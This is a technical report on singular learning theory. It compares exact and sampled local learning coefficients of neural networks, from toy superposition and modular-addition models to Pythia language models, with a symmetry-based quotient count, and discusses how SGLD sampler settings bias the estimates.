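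The difference between local and global values also matters for tests of sampling methods. Lau and colleagues compared estimates at randomly chosen minima with the global coefficient, and they did not expect LLCs to differ much between minima of a linear network. In our example, however, when the true map has rank 10, a minimum with an invertible W₁ again has an LLC of 5,000, while the formula gives a global coefficient of 3,987.5. A perfectly accurate sampler would therefore give an estimate about 25% above the formula at such a point. That gap would be hard to see on the logarithmic scale of their main plot, where estimates follow the formula for networks of up to 100 million parameters.

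### A toy model of superposition

A network uses superposition if it stores more features than it has dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a small model of this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The model compresses its input x into a few hidden numbers with a matrix W, then approximates x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

With six features and two hidden dimensions, W has 12 entries and b has six, so d = 18. Each column of W represents one feature as an arrow in the plane. Rotating all six arrows together leaves the dot products in WᵀW unchanged, and this is the model's only continuous symmetry, so g = 1 and the quotient count is 8.5.

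In the solutions of interest, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. We calculated the LLC of two of these solutions for a squared-error loss and inputs with one active feature each, whose strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Solution | Arrow length | Bias | Loss | Quotient count | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.048 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Pentagon, sixth arrow zero | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.069 | 8.5 | 7 |

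At the hexagon, the loss rises quadratically in all 17 directions other than the rotation, so there is no residual. The pentagon does not represent the sixth feature. If the sixth bias is also negative, the sixth output is zero for every input and stays zero under small changes to the sixth arrow or its bias. These changes don't affect the other five outputs either, because their negative biases keep them at zero when only the sixth feature is active. The three free directions, two for the arrow and one for the bias, lower λ by 1.5. The loss rises quadratically in the remaining 14 directions, so λ is exactly 7.

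A network that ignores a feature has a higher loss and a lower LLC. Chen and colleagues saw this trade-off during training. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of that result, the loss moved in steps, and both the theoretical and the estimated LLC moved in steps in the opposite direction. The residual in this model is modest because ignoring a feature frees only three of the 18 weights.

### Surplus neurons in one hidden layer

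Exact values are rarer for nonlinear networks, but Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives upper bounds for a broad class of them. These networks have an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer, with no biases and a smooth activation that is zero at zero, such as tanh or swish. They have H hidden neurons, but the true function requires only H\*. The main bound applies where all the weights of the surplus neurons are zero.

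With N inputs and M outputs, each needed neuron contributes (N + M)/2, half its number of weights. Kurumadani compares calculating the surplus neurons' contribution to shopping with a limited budget. The budget is the number of incoming weights of the surplus neurons, and the number of their outgoing weights is the most items we may buy. The prices are the orders of the activation's nonzero derivatives at zero. For tanh these are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and with one input and one output there is one item at each price. We buy the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of the last one. The surplus neurons contribute half the number of items bought to the bound.

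Suppose ten tanh neurons connect one input to one output and the true function is zero, so all ten neurons are surplus. The bound on λ is half the number of successive odd numbers that fit into 10, counting fractions. The first three, 1, 3 and 5, add up to 9, and the remaining 1 is a seventh of the next, 7. The total is 22/7, so λ is at most 11/7, or about 1.57. The network has 20 weights and no continuous symmetries, so its quotient count is half of 20, or 10.

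We can get the same number from the volume law. The network computes the sum of aᵢ tanh(bᵢx) over its ten neurons, and tanh(bx) = bx − b³x³/3 + …. The coefficient of x in the output is therefore the sum of aᵢbᵢ, the coefficient of x³ is proportional to the sum of aᵢbᵢ³, and so on. The loss stays below ε only if each coefficient is smaller than about √ε.

In the region where all ten incoming weights bᵢ are smaller than ε^(1/14), this bound contributes a factor of ε^(10/14) to the volume. The coefficient of x then confines one combination of the outgoing weights to a width of √ε/ε^(1/14) = ε^(6/14). Similarly, the coefficient of x³ gives a factor of ε^(4/14), and that of x⁵ gives ε^(2/14). The coefficients from x⁷ onwards are already small enough to impose no restriction. The exponents add up to 22/14 = 11/7.

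Kurumadani's bound can be loose, but for tanh and a single input it agrees with the exact values that Aoyagi derived in 2009. The quotient count is therefore more than six times the true λ in this example, and the ratio grows with the number of neurons. The first k odd numbers add up to k², so 10,000 surplus neurons are enough for only 100 items, and λ is 50 while the quotient count is 10,000. If the true function needs 100 more neurons, λ is 150 and the quotient count is 10,100.

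The learning coefficient depends on the activation function. Swish has nonzero derivatives of orders 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, so its early terms have lower orders than tanh's. With ten surplus neurons, the learning coefficient has a bound of 1.75 for swish and is exactly 2 for eˣ − 1, which has nonzero derivatives of every order. The more distinct powers of x an activation produces at low order, the more constraints the surplus neurons have to satisfy.

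These values are all for weights where the surplus neurons are zero. Weights where the surplus neurons copy the incoming weight of a needed neuron can also represent the true function. With tanh, one input and one output, Kurumadani's bound for such copies is no higher than the bound at zero if there are nine or fewer surplus neurons, and higher if there are ten or more.

Kurumadani's bound can be loose for networks with several inputs. For a network with a linear activation, N = M = H = 100 and a true map of zero, the bound is 5,000, which is no better than the lowest quotient count. The exact value, given above for linear networks, is 3,750.

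### Networks for modular addition

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives closed forms for the learning coefficient of networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p. Grokking is the sudden improvement on unseen examples that some networks show long after fitting their training data. The network's input has 2p entries, one of which marks the first number and one the second. Each of K hidden neurons squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and p outputs indicate the answer.

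The network has 3pK weights. Each neuron has one rescaling symmetry, so the quotient count is K(3p − 1)/2. Cullen and colleagues derive the same value of λ for a generic solution that generalises. In their derivation, changing one neuron's weights can change the computed function in 3p − 1 independent directions. If these directions don't overlap between neurons, λ is half their total across all K neurons. For one network they trained, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, this gives λ = 80,896 and no residual degeneracy.

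We doubt that this value can apply to the actual task, because the formula counts changes to the function that don't affect its output on any of the task's inputs. Each input is one-hot in each half, so adding a constant to a neuron's first p incoming weights and subtracting it from the other p changes no output. This gives K more free directions. The size of the task sets a stricter limit. The task has p² inputs and p outputs, so p³ = 148,877 numbers specify the function on the whole task, fewer than the 161,792 independent directions the formula gives. At generic weights, λ on this task can be at most half of p³, or 74,438.5.

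Cullen and colleagues call the formula a generic reference value and warn that a trained network may have a lower λ. If a solution uses fewer than K distinct neurons, they suggest replacing K by the number it uses, K_eff. But this can leave out the surplus neurons' contribution to λ. The network b(ax)² from the beginning of this report has a single neuron, which is not needed when the correct function is zero. Replacing K by zero would give λ = 0, but the correct value is 1/4.

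They also derive a value for an early stage of training, in which the network memorises examples while its hidden weights barely change. If those weights are treated as fixed, only the pK output weights remain, so λ is at most pK/2, or 27,136 for the same network. In their account of grokking, the network moves from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. The closed forms have the opposite order, with the lower value for memorisation. This doesn't contradict their account, because only the generalising value includes the hidden weights. The evidence for the account comes instead from sampling, in which the estimated LLC peaks and then declines as the network begins to generalise.

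The sampling experiments test the formula's scaling but not its absolute value. The estimates grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts, but they also changed by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings, so Cullen and colleagues caution against exact comparisons with theory.

### How large the residual can be

The factor of two in linear networks depends on all layers having the same width. A linear network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 neurons and 1,000 outputs has 20,100 weights and 200 symmetry dimensions, so the quotient count is 9,950. If the true map is zero, the network represents it whenever the 100 weights between the hidden layers are zero. The other 20,000 weights are then free, and λ is 50. For maps of higher rank, we calculate the following values from Aoyagi's formula.

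| Rank of the true map | λ | Quotient count divided by λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,950 | 1 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1,040 | 9.6 |
| 0 | 50 | 199 |

Here λ is almost proportional to the rank because a few zeros in a narrow layer can cancel the effect of many weights elsewhere. The query and key matrices of an attention head form a similar bottleneck, so heads that use few of their dimensions could also have a large residual.

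Residual degeneracy can therefore range from zero to almost the entire quotient count, even with the architecture fixed. The largest ratios occur when representing the true function requires little or none of the network. When it requires part of the network, that part puts a lower bound on λ, because λ is at least half the number of independent directions in which the weights can change the function to first order.

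We can apply this to a network close in size to the digit classifier, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,024 tanh neurons and 10 outputs. Each needed neuron contributes 397 to λ, and each surplus neuron adds at most 5. If the true function needs 100 neurons, λ is between 39,700 and 44,320 at the weights where the other 924 neurons are zero. That is about a tenth of the quotient count of 406,528. The estimate for the digit classifier is 930 times lower than the quotient count. For the same ratio here, λ would have to be about 437, which allows only one needed neuron.

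The floor of 397 per neuron assumes inputs that vary in all 784 directions, but images of digits don't, since pixels near the edge are nearly always black. So surplus neurons alone are unlikely to explain an estimate as low as 1,000. Either the data remove most of the remaining directions, or the estimate is well below the true LLC.

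## Estimating the learning coefficient by sampling

The figure of about 1,000 for the digit classifier comes from a random walk around its trained weights w\*. Lau and colleagues let a sampler take small, noisy steps near w\* and recorded how far the loss rose on average. Their estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr)$$

Here L_n is the loss on n examples, and the expectation is the average over the sampled weights. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampler favours low-loss weights. We call the product nβ the sampling strength.

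### Why the formula gives λ

Ideally, the sampler visits weights with a probability density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)). Let x be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. By the volume law, the volume of weights with an excess loss close to x is proportional to x^(λ−1), apart from a logarithmic factor. The average excess loss is then

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty x\cdot x^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta x}\,dx}{\int_0^\infty x^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta x}\,dx}=\frac{\lambda}{n\beta}$$

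and multiplying it by nβ gives λ. A direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2 to the result, and one in which it rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4.

This argument works for any inverse temperature β high enough to keep the sampler where the volume law holds. The standard choice, β = 1/log n, comes from the free energy, F_n ≈ nL_n(w\*) + λ log n. Rearranging gives λ ≈ (F_n − nL_n(w\*))/log n, but computing F_n requires an integral over a whole region of weight space, which is infeasible for a large network. In 2013 Watanabe showed that the average of nL_n at a single temperature approximates F_n. He called this average the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). At inverse temperature β, the average is about nL_n(w\*) + λ/β, which matches the free energy when β = 1/log n.

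The loss on n examples also fluctuates randomly around the population loss. In Lau and colleagues' expansion, this adds an error of about √(λβ/2) to the estimate, so β has to shrink as n grows. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates Watanabe's theorem that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large n if β = β₀/log n, for any positive constant β₀. The theory therefore determines how β should shrink with n, but not its value for a given dataset.

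For the digit classifier's 60,000 training images, log n is 11.0, so the standard β gives a sampling strength of about 5,450. An estimate of 1,000 means the loss rose by only 0.18 nats on average. The choice of training images would add a random error of about 7 to the estimate, too small to matter here.

### Keeping the sampler near the trained weights

The LLC describes the neighbourhood of w\*, so the sampler must not drift off to other minima. A hard boundary is awkward for a sampler that moves by following gradients. Lau and colleagues use a Gaussian pull towards w\* instead, which changes the target density to

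$$p(w)\propto\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

where γ is the localisation strength. Replacing the boundary leaves a gap in the theory. The free energy still has an expansion of the same form, but Lau and colleagues only conjecture that its coefficient equals the LLC, under conditions on γ that they leave to future work. Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded region, and a Gaussian pull does not provide one.

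### The sampling algorithm

To draw samples from this density, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. Each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=\frac{\eta}{2}\left[-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w)+\gamma(w^*-w)\right]+\mathcal N(0,\eta)$$

where η is the step size and L_B is the loss on a small random batch of examples. The last term is Gaussian noise with variance η in every weight. The whole procedure is as follows:

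1. Compute L_n(w\*) on the full dataset and start the chain at w = w\*.
2. Draw a batch and record its loss at the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient on the same batch and update the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of steps.
5. Discard the losses from the early part of the chain, known as the burn-in, and average the rest.
6. Subtract L_n(w\*) from the average and multiply by nβ.

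Computing the gradient already requires the batch loss, so each sample takes about as much compute as one training step. Traditional samplers need the gradient on the full dataset at every step.

### How the settings affect the estimate

The true LLC depends on none of these settings, but the estimate depends on all of them. We can calculate their effect exactly for a direction in which the loss rises as ½hu², where u is the distance from w\* and h is the curvature. If the gradients are exact and a = nβh + γ, the expected contribution of this direction after T steps is

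$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\eta a/4}\cdot\left[1-\left(1-\frac{\eta a}{2}\right)^{2T}\right]$$

The correct contribution is 1/2. The three factors after it are the errors due to the pull, the step size and the chain length.

**Step size.** The second factor is greater than 1, so large steps cause overestimates. The error is 3% at ηa = 0.1 and 33% at ηa = 1, and the chain diverges once ηa reaches 4. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that SGLD with a constant step size has the wrong limiting behaviour even for strongly convex losses, so its estimates are probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size.

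Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They check it using the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which corrects numerical errors by accepting each proposed step only with a certain probability. They calculate this probability for a fraction of the steps, for example one in twenty, without rejecting any, and recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95. Their advice for values outside this range appears to be reversed. They suggest increasing the step size when acceptance is too low, but low acceptance indicates large numerical errors, which call for smaller steps.

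**Chain length and burn-in.** The chain starts at w\*, where the loss is low, so the recorded loss rises at first and then levels off. The last factor in our formula describes this rise. A direction takes about 1/(ηa) steps to reach 63% of its final contribution, so flat directions take longest. If a is a million times smaller in the flattest direction than in the steepest, and ηa = 0.1 in the steepest, the flattest direction takes about ten million steps to reach that level.

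A loss trace that is still rising therefore means the estimate is too low. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can indicate a significant underestimate. They recommend lengthening the chain until the trace is flat and averaging only the flat part. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) instead averages over every update, including the burn-in, in a sweep with chains of 160 to 210 updates. Including the burn-in tends to lower the estimates.

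**Localisation strength.** The pull reduces the contribution of every direction, and halves it for directions whose curvature h equals γ/(nβ). If γ is too large, the samples mostly reflect the pull rather than the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 for chains that have problems, but they used γ = 100 for the digit classifier.

**Negative estimates.** The estimate is negative if the sampled weights have a lower average loss than w\*. This can happen when training has not reached a minimum, or when the sampler leaves the neighbourhood of one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derives the estimate for a loss with constant gradient g and no curvature. In our notation, it is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which equals −100 when nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and ‖g‖ = 0.1. A nonzero gradient at w\* also lowers the estimate when the loss has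 curvature, so a positive estimate does not prove that w\* is a minimum.

Smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull can prevent negative estimates, but they also make it more likely that the sampler explores too little. Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent runs by hand in their experiments with an image classifier. They report that these runs were too rare to change the curves.

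**Preconditioning.** When curvatures differ widely, no single step size suits every direction. A preconditioner A gives each weight its own step size by multiplying the gradient and the pull. The noise variance must also be multiplied by A, as in Furman and Lau's update. The later formula by Lau and colleagues omits A from the noise term, which looks like a misprint.

### Validation on deep linear networks

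Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient. They chose the number of hidden layers and the widths at random and gave about half of the weight matrices a random rank, often below full rank. Their published table lists 545 runs.

| Approximate parameters | Hidden layers | Widths | Step size | Steps | n | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
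| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

All runs used γ = 1 and batches of 500 examples, and the estimate used only the last 10% of each chain. Some runs failed because their chains diverged. Lau and colleagues tuned the settings once for each size class rather than for each network.

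The estimates followed the theoretical values across all six classes, both at the exact weights that generated the data and at weights found by training for 50,000 steps. Lau and colleagues plot the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, for each class but do not tabulate it. An estimate 930 times too low would have a relative error of 0.999, so errors that large were not typical in these networks.

The test conditions were more favourable than those for the digit classifier. With n = 10⁶, the sampling strength is about 72,000, so the pull at least halves a direction's contribution only if its curvature is at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. For the digit classifier, with γ = 100, that threshold is about 0.018, and the chains were only 400 steps long.

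The linear networks also used a different loss, squared error, which has no upper limit and so could rise as far as a large λ requires. A classifier's loss often levels off once its predictions are no better than guessing, which caps the estimate.

The networks could also represent their targets exactly, and the targets contained no noise. The loss and its gradient are therefore zero for every example at the true weights, so batches add no noise there, although they usually do with real data. An exact representation also guarantees that the variance of the loss meets a condition in Watanabe's theory. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that condition is for real data.

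### Checks on ReLU networks

No exact λ was available for a deep nonlinear network, so Furman and Lau compared SGLD with MALA, which uses full-dataset gradients and, unlike SGLD, can reject steps. Their ReLU network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and ten outputs, or 850 parameters if every layer has biases. They generated the data from the network and varied the dataset size n from 100 to 100,000. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates at every n, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets.

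This agreement shows that small batches added little error to the estimates in that network. It is weaker evidence that the estimates equal λ, because both samplers used the same β and step size. Any error due to β or to chains that were too short could affect both sets of estimates.

Furman and Lau also tested whether the estimate changes under the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, which leaves the true LLC unchanged. They multiplied one layer by a factor and divided the adjacent one by it, varying the factor over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same up to statistical error.

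However, Furman and Lau used a preconditioner that they set by hand from the known rescaling factor. They needed it because the rescaled network would otherwise have required prohibitively small steps. A preconditioner that matches the rescaling turns each gradient step and its noise into the same step in the new coordinates, so only the pull towards w\* can make a difference. We can therefore conclude little from the check about SGLD without preconditioning.

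### Which samplers recover known values

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. They tested SGLD, two versions of it that adapt each weight's step size using the rules of the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, and two methods that add momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT. Their targets included noise, and all layers of a network had the same width.

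They also compared each estimate with the LLC of the same minimum rather than with the global coefficient. Their benchmark includes "special" minima, where the LLC takes its lowest value, and "generic" minima, for which they calculated the LLC individually. Calculating it individually takes a lot of computation, so they did this only for networks with up to about 10,000 parameters.

Every sampler reached an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range and varied less between networks. Their estimates also followed the order of the true values more closely. Correct ordering matters for many uses of the estimator, and Hoogland and van Wingerden write in *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* that they care more about it than about unbiased values.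 A comparison with the quotient count, however, requires an accurate absolute value.

Plain SGLD's LLC estimates were accurate at generic minima but consistently too low at special minima, which are more degenerate. The two adaptive samplers gave estimates that were too high at generic minima. An SGLD estimate for a very degenerate network may therefore be too low, although the benchmark does not establish by how much outside linear networks.

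Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, it returns values far above d/2 and its loss trace has large spikes. The Adam version gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in its loss trace. They also estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on text, where the true values are unknown. Unlike SGLD, the RMSProp version gave consistent results over training. When its steps were too large, SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values.

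Existing theory does not explain why any of these samplers work. Proofs that SGLD converges usually require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. In a linear network with N weight matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast when N > 1. Other theorems show that Langevin samplers with a fixed step size diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly. In practice, the chains often stay near w\* long enough to give good estimates, and Hitchcock and Hoogland regard what confines them as an open problem.

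### Newer estimators and test cases

Cai's estimator, which builds on Imai's 2019 work, uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean. It therefore does not need a baseline loss L_n(w\*), which is unclear when training has not reached a minimum. Under the volume law, the excess loss has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² also gives λ.

Batch noise inflates this variance, so Cai evaluates several batches at each sampled setting of the weights, estimates the noise from their spread and subtracts it. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the correction removed 77.5% of the raw variance at one stage of training. The method recovered the expected values in toy models with one and two weights. It does not correct errors in the sampler, and a sloping loss still biases the estimate, but upwards instead of downwards.

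More exact values would make it easier to test estimators. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the local learning coefficient (LLC) of any polynomial in two variables. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives exact LLCs for a model with two weight matrices, at solutions where the unused columns are zero, and suggests testing the SGLD estimator against these values as future work.

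## Published estimates beside the quotient count

Weight symmetries account for g/2 of the drop from half the parameter count, d/2, to an estimate λ̂. The rest is residual degeneracy plus any estimation error. The table shows this split for five trained networks. We calculated the quotient counts of the two smaller Pythia models from their published dimensions, using the same method as for Pythia-6.9B.

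| Model and date of the estimate | d | Quotient count | λ̂ | Quotient count ÷ λ̂ | Share covered by symmetries | nβ | γ | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 2023 | 1.86 million | 930,821 | about 1,000 | 930 | 0.11% | 5,450 | 100 | 400 |
| Two-layer transformer, 2024 | 3.36 million | 1.64 million | below 1% of d | over 49 | 1.9–2.0% | 21.7 | 100 | 200 |
| Pythia-14M, 2025 | 14.1 million | 7.01 million | hundreds | 7,000–70,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 300 | 200 |
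| Pythia-1B, 2025 | 1.01 billion | 498 million | hundreds | 0.5–5 million | 1.5% | 30 | 300 | 100 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 2025 | 6.86 billion | 3.41 billion | hundreds | 3.4–34 million | 0.5% | 30 | 300 | 100 |

The digit classifier's estimate is the best documented of the five. Lau and colleagues trained the network on the same images 80 times with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 80 times with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find weights surrounded by a large region of low loss. All the estimates were on the order of 1,000 and varied very little between runs. The estimate is therefore reproducible, but it may not be accurate, because every run used the same sampler settings and would share any bias they cause.

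For the two-layer transformer, Lau and colleagues trained ten copies from different random seeds and ran 20 chains on each. They plot the estimates and describe them as a tiny fraction of the 3.3 million parameters, which we take to mean less than 1%. The exact value hardly affects the share that symmetries cover, which is 1.94% if λ̂ is zero and 1.98% if it is 1% of d.

The Pythia estimates come from Urdshals and colleagues, who in October 2025 sampled nine models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They describe the results as "on the order of hundreds", which we read as 100 to 1,000. Symmetries leave 98.5% of the gap unexplained in Pythia-1B. They explain even less in the other two Pythia models, because Pythia-1B has fewer and unusually wide heads (d_h = 256).

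Lau and colleagues also plot estimates for ResNet18, an image classifier, using γ = 1 and sampling chains of 2,500 or 3,000 steps. They point out that nobody knows the true values for this network, so they compare the estimates only with each other.

### How comparable the rows are

The sampling strengths nβ in the table differ by a factor of about 250. The digit classifier has the standard nβ for its 60,000 training images. The transformer has nβ = 21.7, with β = 1/log 100, which is the standard choice if n is the training batch size of 100. But the transformer was trained on five million text sequences, and with that number as n, the standard nβ would be about 324,000.

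Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 because the standard β was too small for stable estimates in their experiments. They acknowledge that this choice affects the estimates. According to Cullen and colleagues, a larger nβ keeps the sampler closer to the trained weights and lowers the bias, which they give as proportional to 1/log(nβ), but makes the estimates noisier. If nβ is too small, the sampler may cross into the neighbourhood of another minimum. By their formula, the bias at nβ = 30 would be about 2.5 times the bias at nβ = 5,450, all else being equal.

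Urdshals and colleagues use the same nβ and γ for all the Pythia models, but vary the step size and chain length. The step size falls from 10⁻³ for Pythia-14M to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for Pythia-6.9B, and the chains are half as long for models from 1B upwards. Their sampler adapts the step for each weight, so these settings don't directly give the distance it moves. The differences in settings still make comparisons between model sizes weaker than comparisons within a single model. They rely mainly on comparisons between training checkpoints of one model, with all settings held fixed.

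Settings vary just as much in other work. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses step sizes from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³, γ of 1 or 5, and between 400 and 2,000 steps, because each experiment had to be tuned separately to remain numerically stable. No common standard exists for converting one published λ̂ into another.

### Size without growth

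From Pythia-14M to Pythia-6.9B, the number of parameters grows 487-fold, and the quotient count grows by almost the same factor. The estimates stay in the hundreds, so they grow at most about tenfold. Differences in step size and chain length may hide some growth, but symmetries cannot explain the flat trend, because they remove only 0.3% to 1.5% of the parameters in the three models in the table. The upper bound they leave therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters.

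For a deep transformer, g is only a lower bound, so our counts may miss symmetries. Lowering the quotient count of Pythia-6.9B to 1,000 would require symmetries to account for all but 2,000 of its 6.86 billion dimensions, about 200 times as many as we counted. For the digit classifier, the same target would require about 900 times as many as we counted.

Single attention heads make this even less plausible. A head in Pythia-6.9B has about 2.1 million weights and 25,632 symmetry dimensions, so its quotient count is about 1.04 million. That is more than a thousand times the estimate for the whole model, which has 1,024 such heads. The completeness theorems for single attention layers leave little room for undiscovered symmetries inside a head, although Pythia's partial rotary encoding falls between the two cases they cover.

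### Modular addition

Adding two numbers modulo p is a simple enough task for theory to suggest a value of λ for networks trained on it. In October 2023, a group at a hackathon in Melbourne estimated λ for one-layer networks trained on this task, averaging over five runs for each prime p. Their estimates were close to 8p, or about 424 for p = 53.

The group calculated from theory that a network that solves the task has an effective dimension of at least 4p, so they reported agreement to within about a factor of two. They had expected to be off by more than a factor of ten. But they define the learning coefficient as d in a volume law of the form ε^(d/2), which makes it twice λ. If their estimates are in the usual units, the theoretical λ is 2p and the estimates are four times too high. Either way, the error is small compared with the ratios in the table and is in the wrong direction to explain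 them.

These networks learn to represent numbers as positions on circles. Each circle corresponds to one frequency and supports a circuit that can perform the addition. For p = 53, the trained networks contained between four and seven circuits, yet their λ̂ estimates were all within about 10% of each other. If each circuit contributed a fixed amount to λ̂, a network with seven would have an estimate 75% higher than one with four.

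The group also trained the same kind of network on random operations, which assign each pair of numbers an arbitrary answer that is the same in either order, so the network can only memorise. Its λ̂ grew roughly as p², and for p up to 25 it was almost exactly 0.8p² plus a constant. The training set contained 80% of the p² pairs, so each additional example raised λ̂ by about one. At p = 25, this formula gives 500 before the constant, compared with 200 from the formula for networks that generalise. The quadratic fit was worse above 25, which the group attributed to the networks being too small to memorise so many pairs.

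Weight symmetries depend on the architecture, not on which table of answers the network learns. A memorising and a generalising network of the same size therefore have the same g, unless training has made some of their matrices lose rank. The difference between 8p and 0.8p² must come from something other than weight symmetries.

The evidence is less clear on how the estimate depends on the network's size. The hackathon group found that λ̂ rose only slightly with size across architectures whose parameter counts differed by more than a factor of three. In Cullen and colleagues' networks, which have a different architecture, λ̂ grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. Their formula assumes that the network uses every neuron, while the hackathon group's 4p is for the smallest solution that works. For p = 53 and 1,024 neurons, the formula gives 80,896, about 190 times the hackathon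 group's estimate for the same prime. A test on modular addition therefore depends heavily on which solution one believes the network has found.

### Estimates over the course of training

Researchers mostly use λ̂ to follow a network through training, where they need only the changes in λ̂, not its absolute value. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns to fit linear functions from examples in its input. They smoothed the curve of estimates and used its plateaus to divide training into stages.

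The language model went through five stages. It first learned which token tends to follow which, and then common longer sequences. In the third and fourth stages it formed an induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that together find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the same continuation. It converged in the last stage. Across the two models, the estimate rose during some stages and fell during others. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the training with other random seeds.

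The estimates are for weights that are not at a minimum, where the LLC has no strict definition, and they are stable only if γ is large enough. This casts more doubt on the absolute values than on the timing of the stages, which other measurements of the model's behaviour and internal structure support.

The estimate rises smoothly between training steps 2,000 and 90,000 in all but the three smallest Pythia models. Urdshals and colleagues exclude later checkpoints because training appears to have become unstable. The last checkpoint they sampled for Pythia-14M gave a very large estimate, which they also attribute to instability. Estimates generally rise during training, but the hackathon group's estimates for modular addition fell when the network began to generalise, because they closely followed the loss on unseen examples. They did so even though the group calculated them only from training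 data. To get this result, the group adjusted the temperature and prevented the sampler from moving along the gradient.

The orbit dimension g does not follow any of these changes. When training starts, the weight matrices are random and have full rank, so g is already as large as the architecture allows. It can fall only if matrices lose rank during training, which would raise the quotient count. A falling estimate therefore cannot come from new symmetries. A rising estimate could coincide with a loss of symmetry, but the quotient count is a ceiling already hundreds to millions of times higher than λ̂, so raising it would not explain why λ̂ goes up.

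### Estimates for single attention heads

The same argument applies to parts of a network. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, sampled the weights of one attention head at a time and held the rest of the model fixed. They used the same kind of two-layer language model as Hoogland and colleagues, with eight heads in each layer.

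If these heads have the dimensions of the transformer in the table, each has 32,768 weights, excluding biases. The query-key and value-output symmetries contribute 2,048 dimensions. Rotating the residual stream no longer counts as a symmetry, because it would also require changing weights outside the head. Every head therefore has a quotient count of 15,360.

The heads' estimates start out similar but diverge during training. When Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by the shape of their estimate curves alone, the groups matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, a simple algorithm such as induction or bracket matching can describe the heads with low estimates. Those with high estimates memorise many short sequences of tokens, and the estimate rises with the number memorised. Symmetries can't account for any of these differences, because every head has the same symmetries.

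Changing the data also changes the estimates, even though the weights and their symmetries stay the same. Estimates for induction heads were higher on computer code than on general text, while those for several heads that memorise sequences were lower. Two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on general text but clearly different ones on code.

Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that estimates in transformers are accurate, but that they have reason to expect a head with a higher estimate than another to have a higher true value too. The comparisons between heads depend only on this order.

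### Larger and newer models

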